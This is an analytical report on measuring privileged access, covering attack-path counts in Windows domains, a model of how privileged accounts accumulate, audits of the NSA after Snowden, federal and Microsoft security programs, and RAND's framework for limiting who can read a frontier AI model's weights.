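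Heat-ray made 9,000 suggestions over ten rounds. The researchers approved 1,745 of them, using guidelines based on their work with the organization's administrators. The work took less than three hours, and the number of sampled machines with a path to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. More than half of the drop came in the first round, when the researchers removed administrator rights from nine large groups and changed how 69 automated scripts signed in.

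Dunagan and colleagues compared Heat-ray with simpler rules that were allowed the same number of suggestions.

| Method | Sampled machines (of 1,000) with a path to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Let each powerful account sign in to only one machine | Over 776 |
| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | Over 503 |
| Both rules together | Over 240 |
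| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

They also tried removing administrator rights from the groups with the most members. Only 2.4 percent of the 3,000 largest groups had such rights anywhere, so a list of large groups was almost useless. The group rule in the table removed rights from 167 groups, seven more than Heat-ray did, but achieved far less, partly because Heat-ray also changed logins and scripts. Even both rules combined left nearly six times as many dangerous machines as Heat-ray did.

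The 96 percent figure describes the graph after the researchers deleted the approved edges. They did not report how many people lost access they needed. For confidentiality, they reported no count above 1,000, so a machine that could reach 100,000 others before and 1,001 afterward would show no improvement. The organization was not chosen at random, though the researchers expected many others to have the same problem because granting extra rights is often the easiest way to get work done on Windows.

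### Published counts of paths and administrators

No recent study of exposure gives the kind of detail that Dunagan and colleagues gave. Most of the recent figures come from SpecterOps or companies that work with it.

*BloodHound Enterprise*, a 2025 product leaflet from SpecterOps, reports that on average more than 70 percent of users in a Windows domain have at least one path to tier 0. Quest, which markets the product alongside its own tools, says most companies start with an exposure of 70 to 100 percent and should aim for less than 20 percent. Neither company describes the sample behind its figures.

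An average this high is possible because one edge can give every user a path to tier 0. If a default group that contains all users can control a single tier-0 server, exposure is 100 percent. SpecterOps says it often sees tier-0 machines in that position. Suppose 65 of 100 companies have this flaw and the other 35 have an exposure of 15 percent. The average is then about 70 percent, although no company is near it. The average may also make the problem look harder to fix than it is, since each of the 65 could cut its exposure sharply by removing one edge.

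SpecterOps' 2025 report also gives a count of paths from its customer data, with 22 million potential paths at organizations with 10,000 identities. SpecterOps' web page for the report, *The State of Attack Path Management*, gives more than 5 million for organizations with about 1,000 employees. SpecterOps describes the growth as exponential and illustrates it with cities joined by roads. Three cities have 6 possible routes, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. These numbers count only routes that pass through every city and assume a road between every pair, which no company's network resembles.

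The company's own data suggests slower growth. The web page mentions five identities per employee, so 1,000 employees would have about 5,000 identities. Doubling the identities from 5,000 to 10,000 multiplies the paths by about 4.4, so paths grow roughly with the square of the number of identities. That is still fast, but a defender learns little from the total, because it can rise without anyone new being able to reach tier 0. At the invented company, a second route from the contractor to the domain controller would have this effect.

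The reported improvements are hard to compare for similar reasons:

- The 2025 report says customers "often" cut their tier-0 exposure by over 30 percent in the first 30 days. For a company that starts at 70 percent, that could mean a fall to 49 percent or, if SpecterOps means percentage points, to 40. One customer had removed every path by the time the product had been on sale for six months.
- The web page describes a customer that cut its findings by 85 percent in a month. If it began with 100 findings and one of the remaining 15 was open to all users, its exposure would not have moved.

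In a 2024 analysis of accounts copied between directories, SpecterOps found that all the environments it examined synchronized privileged roles and 70 percent synchronized the most powerful administrator roles, but it didn't report the number of environments. Through these links, an intruder who takes over an employee's office account may also gain that person's cloud administrator account.

The most recent direct count of administrators covers workload identities, which are used by software. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) cites research by Entro Labs, part of a company that sells security for these identities, which found that over 5.5 percent of workload identities on AWS were full administrators. At some organizations the share was as high as 18 percent. SpecterOps does not say how many companies or identities Entro examined.

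At a company with 10,000 AWS workload identities, 5.5 percent would be 550 administrators and 18 percent would be 1,800. Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than half of cloud identities could use every permission on every resource, which is about nine times Entro's average. The two companies studied different customers, and Microsoft included human identities and other clouds. Neither figure includes people who could take over one of these administrators, so both understate the number of identities with that power.

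### Why the number moves when access has not changed

Measured exposure depends on which logins the software has on record, and that changes from day to day. SpecterOps explains in *Data retention* that BloodHound Enterprise uses logins as evidence of habits and keeps each one for three days by default. Suppose the night administrator signs in to a shared server every Monday and the software collects data daily. The path through that server stays in the graph for about three days, then disappears until the next Monday. If 300 people can control the server, a measurement on Tuesday will include them, but one on Friday will not. Keeping logins for seven days would include the 300 every day, with no change in anyone's behavior.

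Deleted accounts, by contrast, can keep appearing in BloodHound for 187 days by default if Active Directory's recycle bin is on (180 days in the bin and seven more afterward). A company that deletes thousands of old accounts in January might not see the full effect until July.

Measured exposure also depends on coverage. SpecterOps' *Data quality* describes charts that show how much login and local-administrator data the software obtained from active computers. If a company raises its coverage from 40 to 90 percent of computers, its measured exposure will probably rise, because the data will include existing logins and rights that were missing before. A company with 30 percent exposure at 90 percent coverage may well be safer than one with 20 percent exposure at 40 percent coverage.

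BloodHound's definition of control also changes. The software began with three node types and a few edge types, and by 2025 it had over 30 node types and more than 130 edge types. When SpecterOps added edges for accounts that companies synchronize between Active Directory and Entra, BloodHound found many existing paths to the top administrator group in environments where it had previously shown none. SpecterOps' *Release notes* for 2026 list further additions, including new certificate-related paths in July and November, and broader coverage of GitHub, where many companies keep their code.

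Updates can also lower measured exposure. SpecterOps used to treat every trust relationship between Windows domains as a path, which often produced false alarms, and in 2025 it replaced that edge with four more precise ones. In August 2023, it fixed a fault that had made exposure look too high (SpecterOps, 2023). A customer who compared July with September that year could have mistaken the fix for a real drop in exposure.

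A company that has saved its data can separate changes in its exposure from the effect of a tool update by running both versions of the tool on the same data, as it can when an entitlement tool's rules change. Suppose measured exposure was 20 percent in March and 35 percent in April, after an update. If the old version gives 18 percent on April's data, the company improved by two points and the update added 17.

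The hardest question is what belongs to tier 0. Dark Reading's *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security* notes that neither of Microsoft's models for administrator access lists the systems in tier 0. SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero* (2023) calls Microsoft's description too general to apply and offers its own. BloodHound Enterprise has a default list, but SpecterOps' *Getting Started with BHE* (2025) tells customers to add other assets by hand, such as the account that synchronizes users with Azure, administrators' dedicated workstations, and password managers that can change tier-0 passwords. Windows' built-in protection for privileged accounts can't be used as the definition either, because it misses some tier-0 accounts, according to SpecterOps' *AdminSDHolder* (2025).

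SpecterOps' *Tier Zero members* defines tier 0 as the objects with full control over the environment and any objects that control those. Applied repeatedly, this rule would include everyone with a control path. At the invented company, all six identities would belong to tier 0, and BloodHound's exposure would be zero because nobody outside tier 0 would have a path. For the measure to be useful, someone has to decide which control is intended and which is accidental. An administrator might reasonably place the help-desk clerk in tier 0, because resetting administrators' passwords is part of the job. BloodHound's exposure would then drop from five principals to four, although the clerk's power would be unchanged.

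Adding a machine to tier 0 raises the exposure percentage. If the company realizes that its backup server holds a copy of the domain controller and adds the server to tier 0, everyone who manages backups is immediately counted as exposed. The increase corrects an earlier undercount, but a manager who is judged on the percentage has a reason to delay adding the server.

Counting tier-0 members together with outsiders who have a path solves part of the problem. The invented company's total is six whether or not the clerk is a member. The total would still rise when the backup server was added to the list of tier-0 objects, so a company that wants to compare years needs to save the list with each result and recalculate the earlier figure whenever the list changes.

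## How the number of privileged accounts changes over time

A count of privileged accounts, like an exposure percentage, describes a single day. Privileged accounts have powers over systems or other accounts that ordinary users lack, so they include tier 0 accounts and those of many lesser administrators. Organizations continually add and remove them, and the rates at which they do so determine where the count settles. A one-off purge lowers the count but doesn't change either rate, so the count drifts back up. At the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, the count rose after a purge in 2013, but the agency has kept the numbers secret.

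### Grants, removals and the level between them

Suppose *g* accounts gain privilege each month and a fraction ρ of the existing ones lose it. A company with *n* privileged accounts now will have this many next month:

*n* + *g* − ρ*n*

The count stops changing when removals equal grants, or ρ*n* = *g*, so it tends to *g*/ρ. With six grants a month and a removal rate of 2 percent a month, it tends to 6 ÷ 0.02, or 300 accounts. At 100 accounts the company removes only two a month, so the count grows.

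If 2 percent of privileged accounts lose their privilege each month, the average account keeps it for 50 months. If six accounts gain privilege each month, multiplying six by 50 gives the same total of 300 privileged accounts.

The distance from the settled level shrinks by the fraction ρ every month, so the count after *t* months is

*n*ₜ = *g*/ρ + (*n*₀ − *g*/ρ)(1 − ρ)ᵗ

If the company purges its 300 accounts down to 100 and changes nothing else, two years later it has 300 − 200 × 0.98²⁴, or about 177 accounts. The table compares the purge with changes to the rates, all starting from 300 accounts.

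| Change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Settled level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge to 100, same rates | 143 | 177 | 240 | 300 |
| No purge, removal rate raised from 2% to 6% | 195 | 145 | 105 | 100 |
| No purge, grants cut from six a month to two | 257 | 223 | 160 | 100 |
| Purge to 100 and grants cut to two | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the first year and a half, a purge leaves fewer privileged accounts than a higher removal rate does. After that, the higher removal rate leaves fewer. Cutting grants leads to the same level of 100 but takes much longer, because the old accounts are still removed at only 2 percent a month. The reduction from a purge lasts only if the company also changes *g* or ρ.

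The number of accounts removed does not by itself show whether the total is falling. At its settled level of 300 accounts, the company can truthfully report removing 72 a year, but it grants about as many, so the count stays the same. A small fall in the count is also weak evidence of progress. If grants and removals happen independently at these average rates, the count will typically differ by about 11 from one year to the next by chance.

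The model treats *g* and ρ as constants, but both can change over time. If a company doubles its staff, it will probably make about twice as many grants, and the settled level will rise to 600 even if nobody has become careless. An organization can tell which rate has changed from a log of every grant and removal, but not from a yearly count.

### Where new privileged accounts come from

New administrators need privileged accounts, so hiring adds to *g*. This source is probably the easiest to control, because the personnel department knows when people leave and the company can close their accounts that day.

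Job changes are harder to track because people often keep their old roles, as the billing engineer did. If both of her roles are privileged, the number of privileged accounts stays the same, but her privileged role assignments rise from one to two.

Emergency grants are few but can last for years. For example, an administrator may give a contractor full rights to repair a failed server overnight, and by morning everyone has forgotten about it. If a company makes five such grants a year and removes them at the usual 2 percent a month, about 21 will eventually be in place at any time. If each grant expires after a day, there will almost never be any.

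A merger adds many privileged accounts at once. If a company with 300 privileged accounts buys a firm with 150, it then has 450. Even if the combined company keeps to six grants a month, 92 of the extra 150 will remain after two years. It will probably make more grants than before because it has more staff and systems, which would also raise the level at which the total settles.

Software accounts have no retirement date, and often no manager who would notice that they are idle. Suppose an organization grants privilege to six accounts a month, five belonging to people and one to software. If 2.5 percent of the people's accounts and 1 percent of the software accounts lose privilege each month, the number of privileged accounts eventually levels off at 200 for people and 100 for software. Software then holds a third of the privileged accounts despite receiving only a sixth of the grants, and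 a company that reviews only its human administrators does not check that third.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator at the NSA, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013 and gave some of them to newspapers. When the first stories appeared in June 2013, the agency began a program of 40 security measures called Secure the Net. One was meant to cut the number of privileged users, and another the number of data transfer agents, who are allowed to use removable media such as USB drives to move data into or out of NSA systems.

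In June 2015 the NSA told the intelligence committees in Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives. Congress asked for an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). From January to July 2016, the auditors visited four sites and examined the seven initiatives that they thought mattered most for insider threats. They found that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four but had failed on the other three, which were the monitoring of privileged users and both reductions.

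The NSA could not show a reduction because it had no reliable starting count. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a count of privileged users from a spreadsheet kept by hand. NSA officials told the auditors they no longer had that spreadsheet. Staff had also kept the list of data transfer agents by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the breach. Motherboard pointed out that the auditors did not explain how the spreadsheet disappeared, and raised the possibility, without offering evidence, that someone inside or outside the agency wanted the lists gone.

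The NSA then made people apply again for access they already held.

| | Privileged users | Data transfer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting count | From a spreadsheet the NSA no longer had | An estimate that officials admitted they could not support |
| Who had to re-apply | Some users | Everyone |
| Period of re-application | July to September 2013 | January to March 2014 |
| NSA marked the reduction complete | July 2013 | March 2014 |
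| What happened next | Steady rise, on a timeline that runs to May 2016 | Steady rise over the following 12 months |
| Published figures | None, the NSA redacted them | None, the NSA redacted them |

The NSA marked the cut in privileged users complete in the month re-application began, two months before re-application ended. The deputy chief information officer said the agency had arbitrarily chosen which users lost access, and that officials read each person's justification before restoring their access. Users who kept their privileged access did not have to justify it.

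The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that making privileged users re-apply had given the NSA a usable baseline, but objected that the NSA reported this baseline as a reduction when it should have been the starting point for reductions. For example, an agency might guess that it has 1,000 privileged users, make them all re-apply, approve 700 and report a 30 percent cut. If it actually had 650 at the start, the number has gone up.

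The deputy chief information officer defended the exercise for data transfer agents by telling the auditors that its purpose was to identify and vet the agents, not to reduce their number. That is a reasonable purpose, but the agency had recorded the exercise as completing a measure to reduce the number of agents.

Because of the redactions, the public knows the direction of the change but not its size. Some of the rise in data transfer agents might be late approvals from the re-application, since that series starts in the month the re-application ended. That explanation does not work for privileged users, because the auditors' statistics for them begin in March 2014, six months after the re-application ended.

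The auditors had three counts of data transfer agents, from March 2014, September 2014 and March 2015. An analyst can use three evenly spaced counts to estimate the level at which the number will settle, because in the model each increase is a fixed fraction of the one before. Counts of 100, 123 and 143, for example, rise by 23 and then by 20, which gives a settled level of about 276. If the last count were 144, the estimate would be about 364. Publishing the three numbers would therefore have shown how fast the count was rising, but not reliably where it would stop.

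The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. The NSA had not set out how it would carry out the measures or judge when they were complete, and the deputy chief information officer said repeatedly that the agency had cared more about taking action than about assessing particular risks. The auditors wanted consistent rules for approving privileged access, and a periodic comparison of the number of privileged users with the number the agency's work required. In the model, the approval rules would affect *g* and the comparison would affect ρ. FCW's *Watchdog* reported that the recommendations were fully redacted, but the substance of this recommendation is still readable in the body of the audit.

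### The agency's reply and the later audit

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to the tone. Its chief information officer called the progress since 2013 a good news story and asked the auditors to reword the sentence about taking action, arguing that the agency had acted urgently after a serious breach. The auditors agreed that it had acted urgently but did not change the sentence. They also said the agency had not explained how it would make approvals consistent.

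In its reply, the NSA mentioned that its mission changes daily with world events and that it does most of the technical work for a new computing environment shared by all the intelligence agencies. It did not give this as the reason for the rise in privileged users, but the shared environment could explain part of the rise, because a new system needs administrators however strict the approvals are. Without the figures, an outsider can't tell necessary growth from careless growth.

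When the audit became public in 2017, the NSA told FCW in a statement that it operated one of the most complicated IT environments in the world and had kept improving its controls, but it gave no numbers.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) followed in December. The NSA redacted almost all of the report's findings, and the released text gives no count of privileged users. The readable recommendations, made more than four years after Snowden's leaks, still concern more basic inventories: verifying every device on the network, finding all the enclaves (separate networks closed off from the main one), and identifying the most sensitive places where data transfer agents work. Of ten recommendations, the auditors classed eight as unresolved, meaning the agency had not agreed to them or had not proposed an adequate fix, and two as agreed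 but not yet carried out.

### The plan to cut administrators by 90 percent

In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a much more ambitious target of cutting the agency's system administrators by about 90 percent, from about 1,000 to roughly 100, according to a Reuters report in The Fiscal Times. The agency said the effort began before Snowden's leaks and had since sped up. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take several years, as a cloud system took over the work of moving and storing data.

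The NSA's privileged users include network administrators as well as system administrators. The 2016 audit found that the agency had counted its system administrators and removed privileges from those who did not need them, but that its total number of privileged users kept rising. Both findings could be true if the number of other privileged users increased. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking how close the agency came to 90 percent.

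Automation also improves security by less than the headline reduction in privileged users. A program that moves files between secret systems needs permission to read and write them. If 900 people lose that permission and 50 programs gain it, there are far fewer people to bribe or deceive, which was the aim after Snowden. But the people who maintain the programs can still reach all the files, so they should be counted as privileged users.

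### The federal sprint of 2015

In June 2015 the US government's chief information officer gave federal agencies 30 days to improve their security, in an effort called the Cybersecurity Sprint. *M-16-04*, a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' security, lists "reviewing and reducing the number of privileged user accounts" among the required actions.

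The Office of Management and Budget's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016) records that 23 of the 24 largest agencies had finished their reviews of privileged users by 31 August 2015, but its account of the sprint does not give the number of accounts they removed. In the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*, the chief information officer wrote that agencies were reducing the number of privileged users, but also gave no figure.

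The government did publish the share of privileged users who signed in with a secure identity card.

| Group | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | 25% | 81% |
| Department of Defense | 38% | 51% |
| All 24 agencies | 32% | 62% |

This was a real improvement because a stolen password alone no longer opens an account that requires a card. But the percentage of privileged users with cards doesn't measure how many privileged accounts there are. An agency with 1,000 privileged users, of whom 330 have cards, can reach 75 percent by issuing 420 more cards. It can also reach 75 percent by removing privileges from 560 users without cards, which leaves 330 cardholders among 440 privileged users. The second option gives an attacker far fewer privileged users to target.

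The definition also changed during the sprint, when the Office of Management and Budget specified that sign-in had to use the card and meet the government's highest level of assurance. This may partly explain why the Department of Education's figure fell from 84 to 27 percent while several other agencies' figures rose from zero to 100 percent.

The averages give some indication of how the number of privileged users changed, because the Office of Management and Budget weighted them by how many people at each agency had privileged accounts. The combined figures of 32 percent in 2014 and 62 percent in 2015 imply that the Department of Defense had about 54 percent of all privileged users in 2014 and about 63 percent in 2015. That increase would fit a cut of roughly a third at the civilian agencies with no change at Defense, or growth of about half at Defense with no change elsewhere. However,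 the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which is coarse enough that the true shares may hardly have changed.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and has published four progress reports on it. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025), the company said the effort was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative overview* lists reducing the number of identities with excessive privileges and using just-in-time access among the initiative's aims.

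Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants that the company removed, a tenant being a separate directory with its own accounts and administrators. Campus Technology reported in April 2025 that Microsoft had removed over 6.3 million tenants. If that is a running total, Microsoft removed only about 550,000 in the seven months after September, as one would expect once a company has cleared a backlog.

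Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company had removed 1.4 million unused apps by July 2026. The earlier figure of 730,000 came from what Microsoft described as a full pass through all its production and office tenants. If the 1.4 million includes those apps, Microsoft removed another 670,000 in the following 22 months, or about 30,000 a month. Microsoft may have widened its definition of an unused app. If it did not, apps kept falling out of use at a considerable rate after the full pass, and they would have accumulated again without continued removal.

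Apps and tenants are not the same as privileged accounts, since many unused apps can do very little. For administrators, the September 2024 report says only that Microsoft had "significantly reduced" the elevated roles with access to its engineering systems, and Practical 365's *Practical Protection Learning from Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* quotes nearly the same words from one of the reports. The phrase doesn't show how many roles there were or how many were removed.

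Microsoft's later summaries grade progress on objectives instead. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five of 28 objectives as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three at their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. Microsoft assigns these grades itself, and readers can't convert them into a number of accounts.

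Public counts that follow one organization's tier-0 accounts from year to year are hard to find. The NSA redacted its counts of privileged users, the federal government published the share of privileged users with secure sign-in, and Microsoft's summaries use adjectives and grades instead of counts. An organization may have good reasons to keep the number of administrators secret, since it is somewhat useful to an attacker. It could still show the trend without revealing the number by publishing an index with the first year set to 100.

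Microsoft's way of organizing the work is more useful to other companies than its totals. It divides the work on each security standard into three kinds of activity. "Start Right" gives developers templates that follow the standard from the beginning, which corresponds to lowering *g*. "Stay Right" uses automatic enforcement and monitoring to keep existing systems in line. "Get Right" takes an inventory and corrects what is already wrong, which is the purge. For example, Microsoft deleted millions of test tenants and built a new system for creating them that strictly limits their lifetime, so fewer old ones should accumulate.

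Microsoft warned in 2024 that it would often never reach 100 percent of a standard because the amount of work changes as the company proceeds. The changing total makes percentages hard to interpret, but it describes a large company more accurately than a finished project would.

### How much periodic reviews remove

In a periodic access review, managers check who has access and confirm or withdraw each grant. NIST requires such reviews, and many companies hold them once or twice a year. The programs above give little evidence that reviews remove much access. The federal figure of 23 agencies out of 24 measures whether reviews took place, so an agency whose managers approved every grant would still count as having done its review. The NSA's re-application was stricter than an ordinary review, at least for the users it covered, because they lost access unless they asked for it back, but the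 count still rose afterwards.

Microsoft drew a similar lesson in July 2026, writing that security foundations last only if a company checks them continuously rather than auditing them periodically. That fits the NSA's experience, but Microsoft published no comparison of the two approaches, and it sells tools for continuous validation.

Like administrators, reviewers have an incentive to leave access in place, since only a mistaken removal brings complaints. Sonrai Security's customers received few requests after blocking unused permissions, which suggests that managers could be stricter.

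The model shows how much the strictness of a review matters. The company below makes six grants a month, loses 2 percent of accounts a month for ordinary reasons such as people leaving, and holds a review every year. The table gives the level the count reaches after many years.

| Share of accounts removed at each yearly review | Count just before the review | Count just after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
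| 5% | 254 | 241 |
| 10% | 220 | 198 |
| 20% | 174 | 139 |
| 50% | 106 | 53 |

A review in which managers approve 95 percent of the list takes a lot of work and lowers the count by less than a fifth. Repeating this review every quarter would lower the count to about 167 just before each one, roughly the same as a yearly review that removes 20 percent of the list. More frequent reviews can therefore make up for some leniency, as long as managers don't become more lenient when they review more often.

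The date of the count matters too. If a review removes 20 percent of privileged accounts, the company has 174 the day before and 139 the day after. If it counted before the review one year and after it the next, it would report a 20 percent fall without having improved.

Expiry dates prompt regular reviews without anyone having to organize them. If every grant ends after a year unless a manager renews it, and managers renew 80 percent, the company above settles at about 174 accounts. If renewal is automatic, it settles at 300, the same as with no expiry dates.

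## Who can read a frontier model's weights

An AI developer that wants to know whether access to its weights is shrinking first has to decide whom to count. A list of employees with permission to open the files omits many other people who could obtain a copy. A fuller count covers every weight reader, meaning any person or workload identity able to obtain a readable copy of the weights, directly or through a control path. This definition excludes anyone who holds an encrypted file but has no way to get the key. It also excludes the millions of people who use a model through a website, because they receive only its answers.

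Someone can use a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, that Anthropic closed it on the day it found out, and that nobody took any weights.

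### Five layers of readers

Weight readers fall into five layers, depending on how they could get a copy.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | How a member could get a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Standing readers | People whose accounts can open the weights at any time | Copy the files |
| Eligible readers | People who may request access for a limited period | Request access, then copy the files |
| Administrators | People who control the access rules, the code that loads the weights, the keys or the host machines | Grant themselves access, or change what the system does with the weights |
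| Partner staff | Employees of cloud companies and hardware suppliers | Use their control of the machines |
| Software | Servers, training jobs, backup programs and AI agents | Read the weights in the course of their work, then send them elsewhere |

People with standing read access are the easiest to list, but some may not think of themselves as having it. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of weight security, said in an interview that the staff who need the weights for their jobs include model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights. A researcher who uses such software to study one small part of a model could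 therefore copy all of it.

Eligible readers who need a colleague's approval can steal a copy of the weights only if they give a convincing reason or the colleague is an accomplice. Two dishonest employees who are allowed to approve each other's requests can therefore get a copy together.

Administrators who never open a weight file in their work may still be able to read the weights. Developers can encrypt stored weights, but an ordinary machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine may be able to reach the readable copy in its memory. An engineer who can edit the loading code could make it save a second copy, and someone who manages the keys could decrypt a stolen file. RAND's access rules cover this group because they apply to the weights, to code that can reach them, and to settings that affect their security.

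Partner staff are in a similar position if the developer rents its computers. Confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area and runs only approved code there, could prevent many of them from reading the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the only graphics processor then offering it was not ready for wide use and that its maker had not designed it to resist physical attack.

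The count always includes software, because every server that answers customers has to load the weights. An ordinary program sends a copy of the weights elsewhere only if someone has altered or taken over the program, so the people who control it count as administrators. AI agents need separate attention because they choose many of their own actions. An agent that can submit jobs to a cluster holding the weights belongs in this layer even if nobody gave it permission to open the files.

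The layers overlap, so adding them up can count some people more than once. Suppose a developer has 10 standing readers, 70 eligible readers, 40 administrators and 15 partner staff with control of its machines. If 25 of the administrators are also eligible readers, the total is 110 people. A report that covered only standing access would give the total as 10.

### RAND's security levels and the problem of extra copies

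RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Main requirements for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of employees, with a log |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, a record of every interaction |
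| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, no persistent access, caps on the number of people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5. The step from SL2 to SL3 affects the number of people who can read the weights most. At SL2 the full development team may have access, and the level does not aim to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A developer could therefore meet SL2 with several hundred readers.

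SL2 does require developers to either prevent unauthorized copies of the weights or regularly search their networks for them. RAND warns that an organization may have several untracked copies, for example because researchers put the weights on a separate server to work with them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make another copy themselves. RAND describes centralization as a prerequisite for many other controls, since a strict rule on one copy does not protect another.

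An untracked copy also makes the count of readers unreliable. If 30 people can read the official copy and a researcher puts a second one on a team server with 140 users, the model has up to 170 readers. The developer's records still show 30, and that count could drop to 20 while the true number stays at 140 or more.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a copy. RAND advises it to assume that thieves could take a compressed version, because models that store each weight in four bits still perform decently. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which only some parts handle each request, and RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A search for files of exactly the original size would miss compressed and partial copies.

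### How people can use weights without copying them

At SL3, even authorized users have to work through interfaces that resist copying, and RAND offers three kinds.

One kind runs only functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, the function accepts text and returns the model's next words. For further training, RAND suggests one function that runs a researcher's input through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another that works backward from an error in those results to show how the input contributed to it. The researcher gets the numbers needed for the experiment while the weights stay on the server. The functions have to be chosen carefully because, as RAND points out, an employee could get every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time.

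The second kind lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much output they receive. RAND suggests capping the yearly total at less than 1 percent of the size of the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this need not hamper research much, because people can't take in more than about 100 bits per second. A researcher who wants a chart, for example, can receive the few numbers behind it and draw it on their own computer.

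RAND also gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher. One person would need 83 years to extract a 1-terabyte model at that rate. But RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the time to about eight years. An intruder who controlled 50 accounts, the maximum RAND suggests, could extract the useful part in two months.

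The quota also conflicts with the yearly limit. Fifty people who each used 1 gigabyte a month would extract 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a 1-terabyte model. To stay under 1 percent, they would have to share 10 gigabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes each per month. The developer therefore has to enforce the limit on the total, regardless of each person's quota.

RAND's third option is for work that needs unlimited access to the weights, such as some interpretability research. People work on a computer with no outside connections, in a room they cannot enter or leave with electronic devices. They can read all the weights, but can take out only what they remember or write on paper. This option depends on good searches at the door and costs more than the others.

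People who use a well-designed interface of the first two kinds cannot read the weights, but the engineers who maintain the interface can. People in the isolated room can read the weights but should not be able to take them out, so it would be better for a developer to list these people separately.

Text-only access may not be completely safe either. Nevo said that some experts thought attackers would easily learn to reconstruct a model's weights from its answers, while others thought this was mathematically impossible. If the first group is right, an interface that returns only text would still need a limit on how much each user can ask.

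### How many readers are too many

RAND's SL3 benchmark sets separate caps on the people who use the more flexible kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code, with limited output | 100 |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 |
| Ability to make copies of the weights | 20 |

Up to 170 people could have one of these kinds of access if the groups did not overlap, but only 20 of them would have permission to make a copy. Each full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. No one would have persistent access, and employees with access would undergo extensive screening every six months.

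RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and they disagreed about how few people should be authorized to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls sharply, for example to "the low tens". Others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Part of the disagreement may come from using the word "access" for different things. A limit of 20 people is hard to accept if everyone else can no longer work with the model, but much easier if it applies only to copying the weights and hundreds of others can use restricted interfaces. RAND similarly says that better interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. But the experts disagreed about limits on output. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would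 be ineffective and very disruptive. Someone who holds the second view has no easy way to reduce the number of readers without slowing research.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights in 2024, even at the labs that took security most seriously. To argue for limiting access to fewer people, he gave the example of a chief executive who is 98 percent sure, for each of 50 employees, that the person would never steal the weights. The chance that none of the 50 does so is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so a theft is more likely than not. This result depends heavily on the 98 percent figure.

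| People with full access | Chance of a leak if each person is 98% safe | Chance of a leak if each person is 99.9% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 26% |

Nevo called the estimate simplistic. It assumes that employees act independently, although a foreign intelligence service might recruit several of them, and that anyone who tries to steal the weights succeeds. If the 2 percent risk were realistic over a few years, nearly every lab with hundreds of readers would already have lost its weights to an employee. RAND knew of only one or two leaks of leading models by 2024. Either the true risk per person is well below 2 percent or some thefts have gone unnoticed. The risk in both columns grows with the number of readers, so the case for having fewer readers doesn't depend on the exact figure.

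### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's policy history page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to remove persistent, high-privilege access to its model weights and to give researchers tools that do not expose the weights directly. In May 2025 the company announced that it had implemented a version of these access controls as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model.

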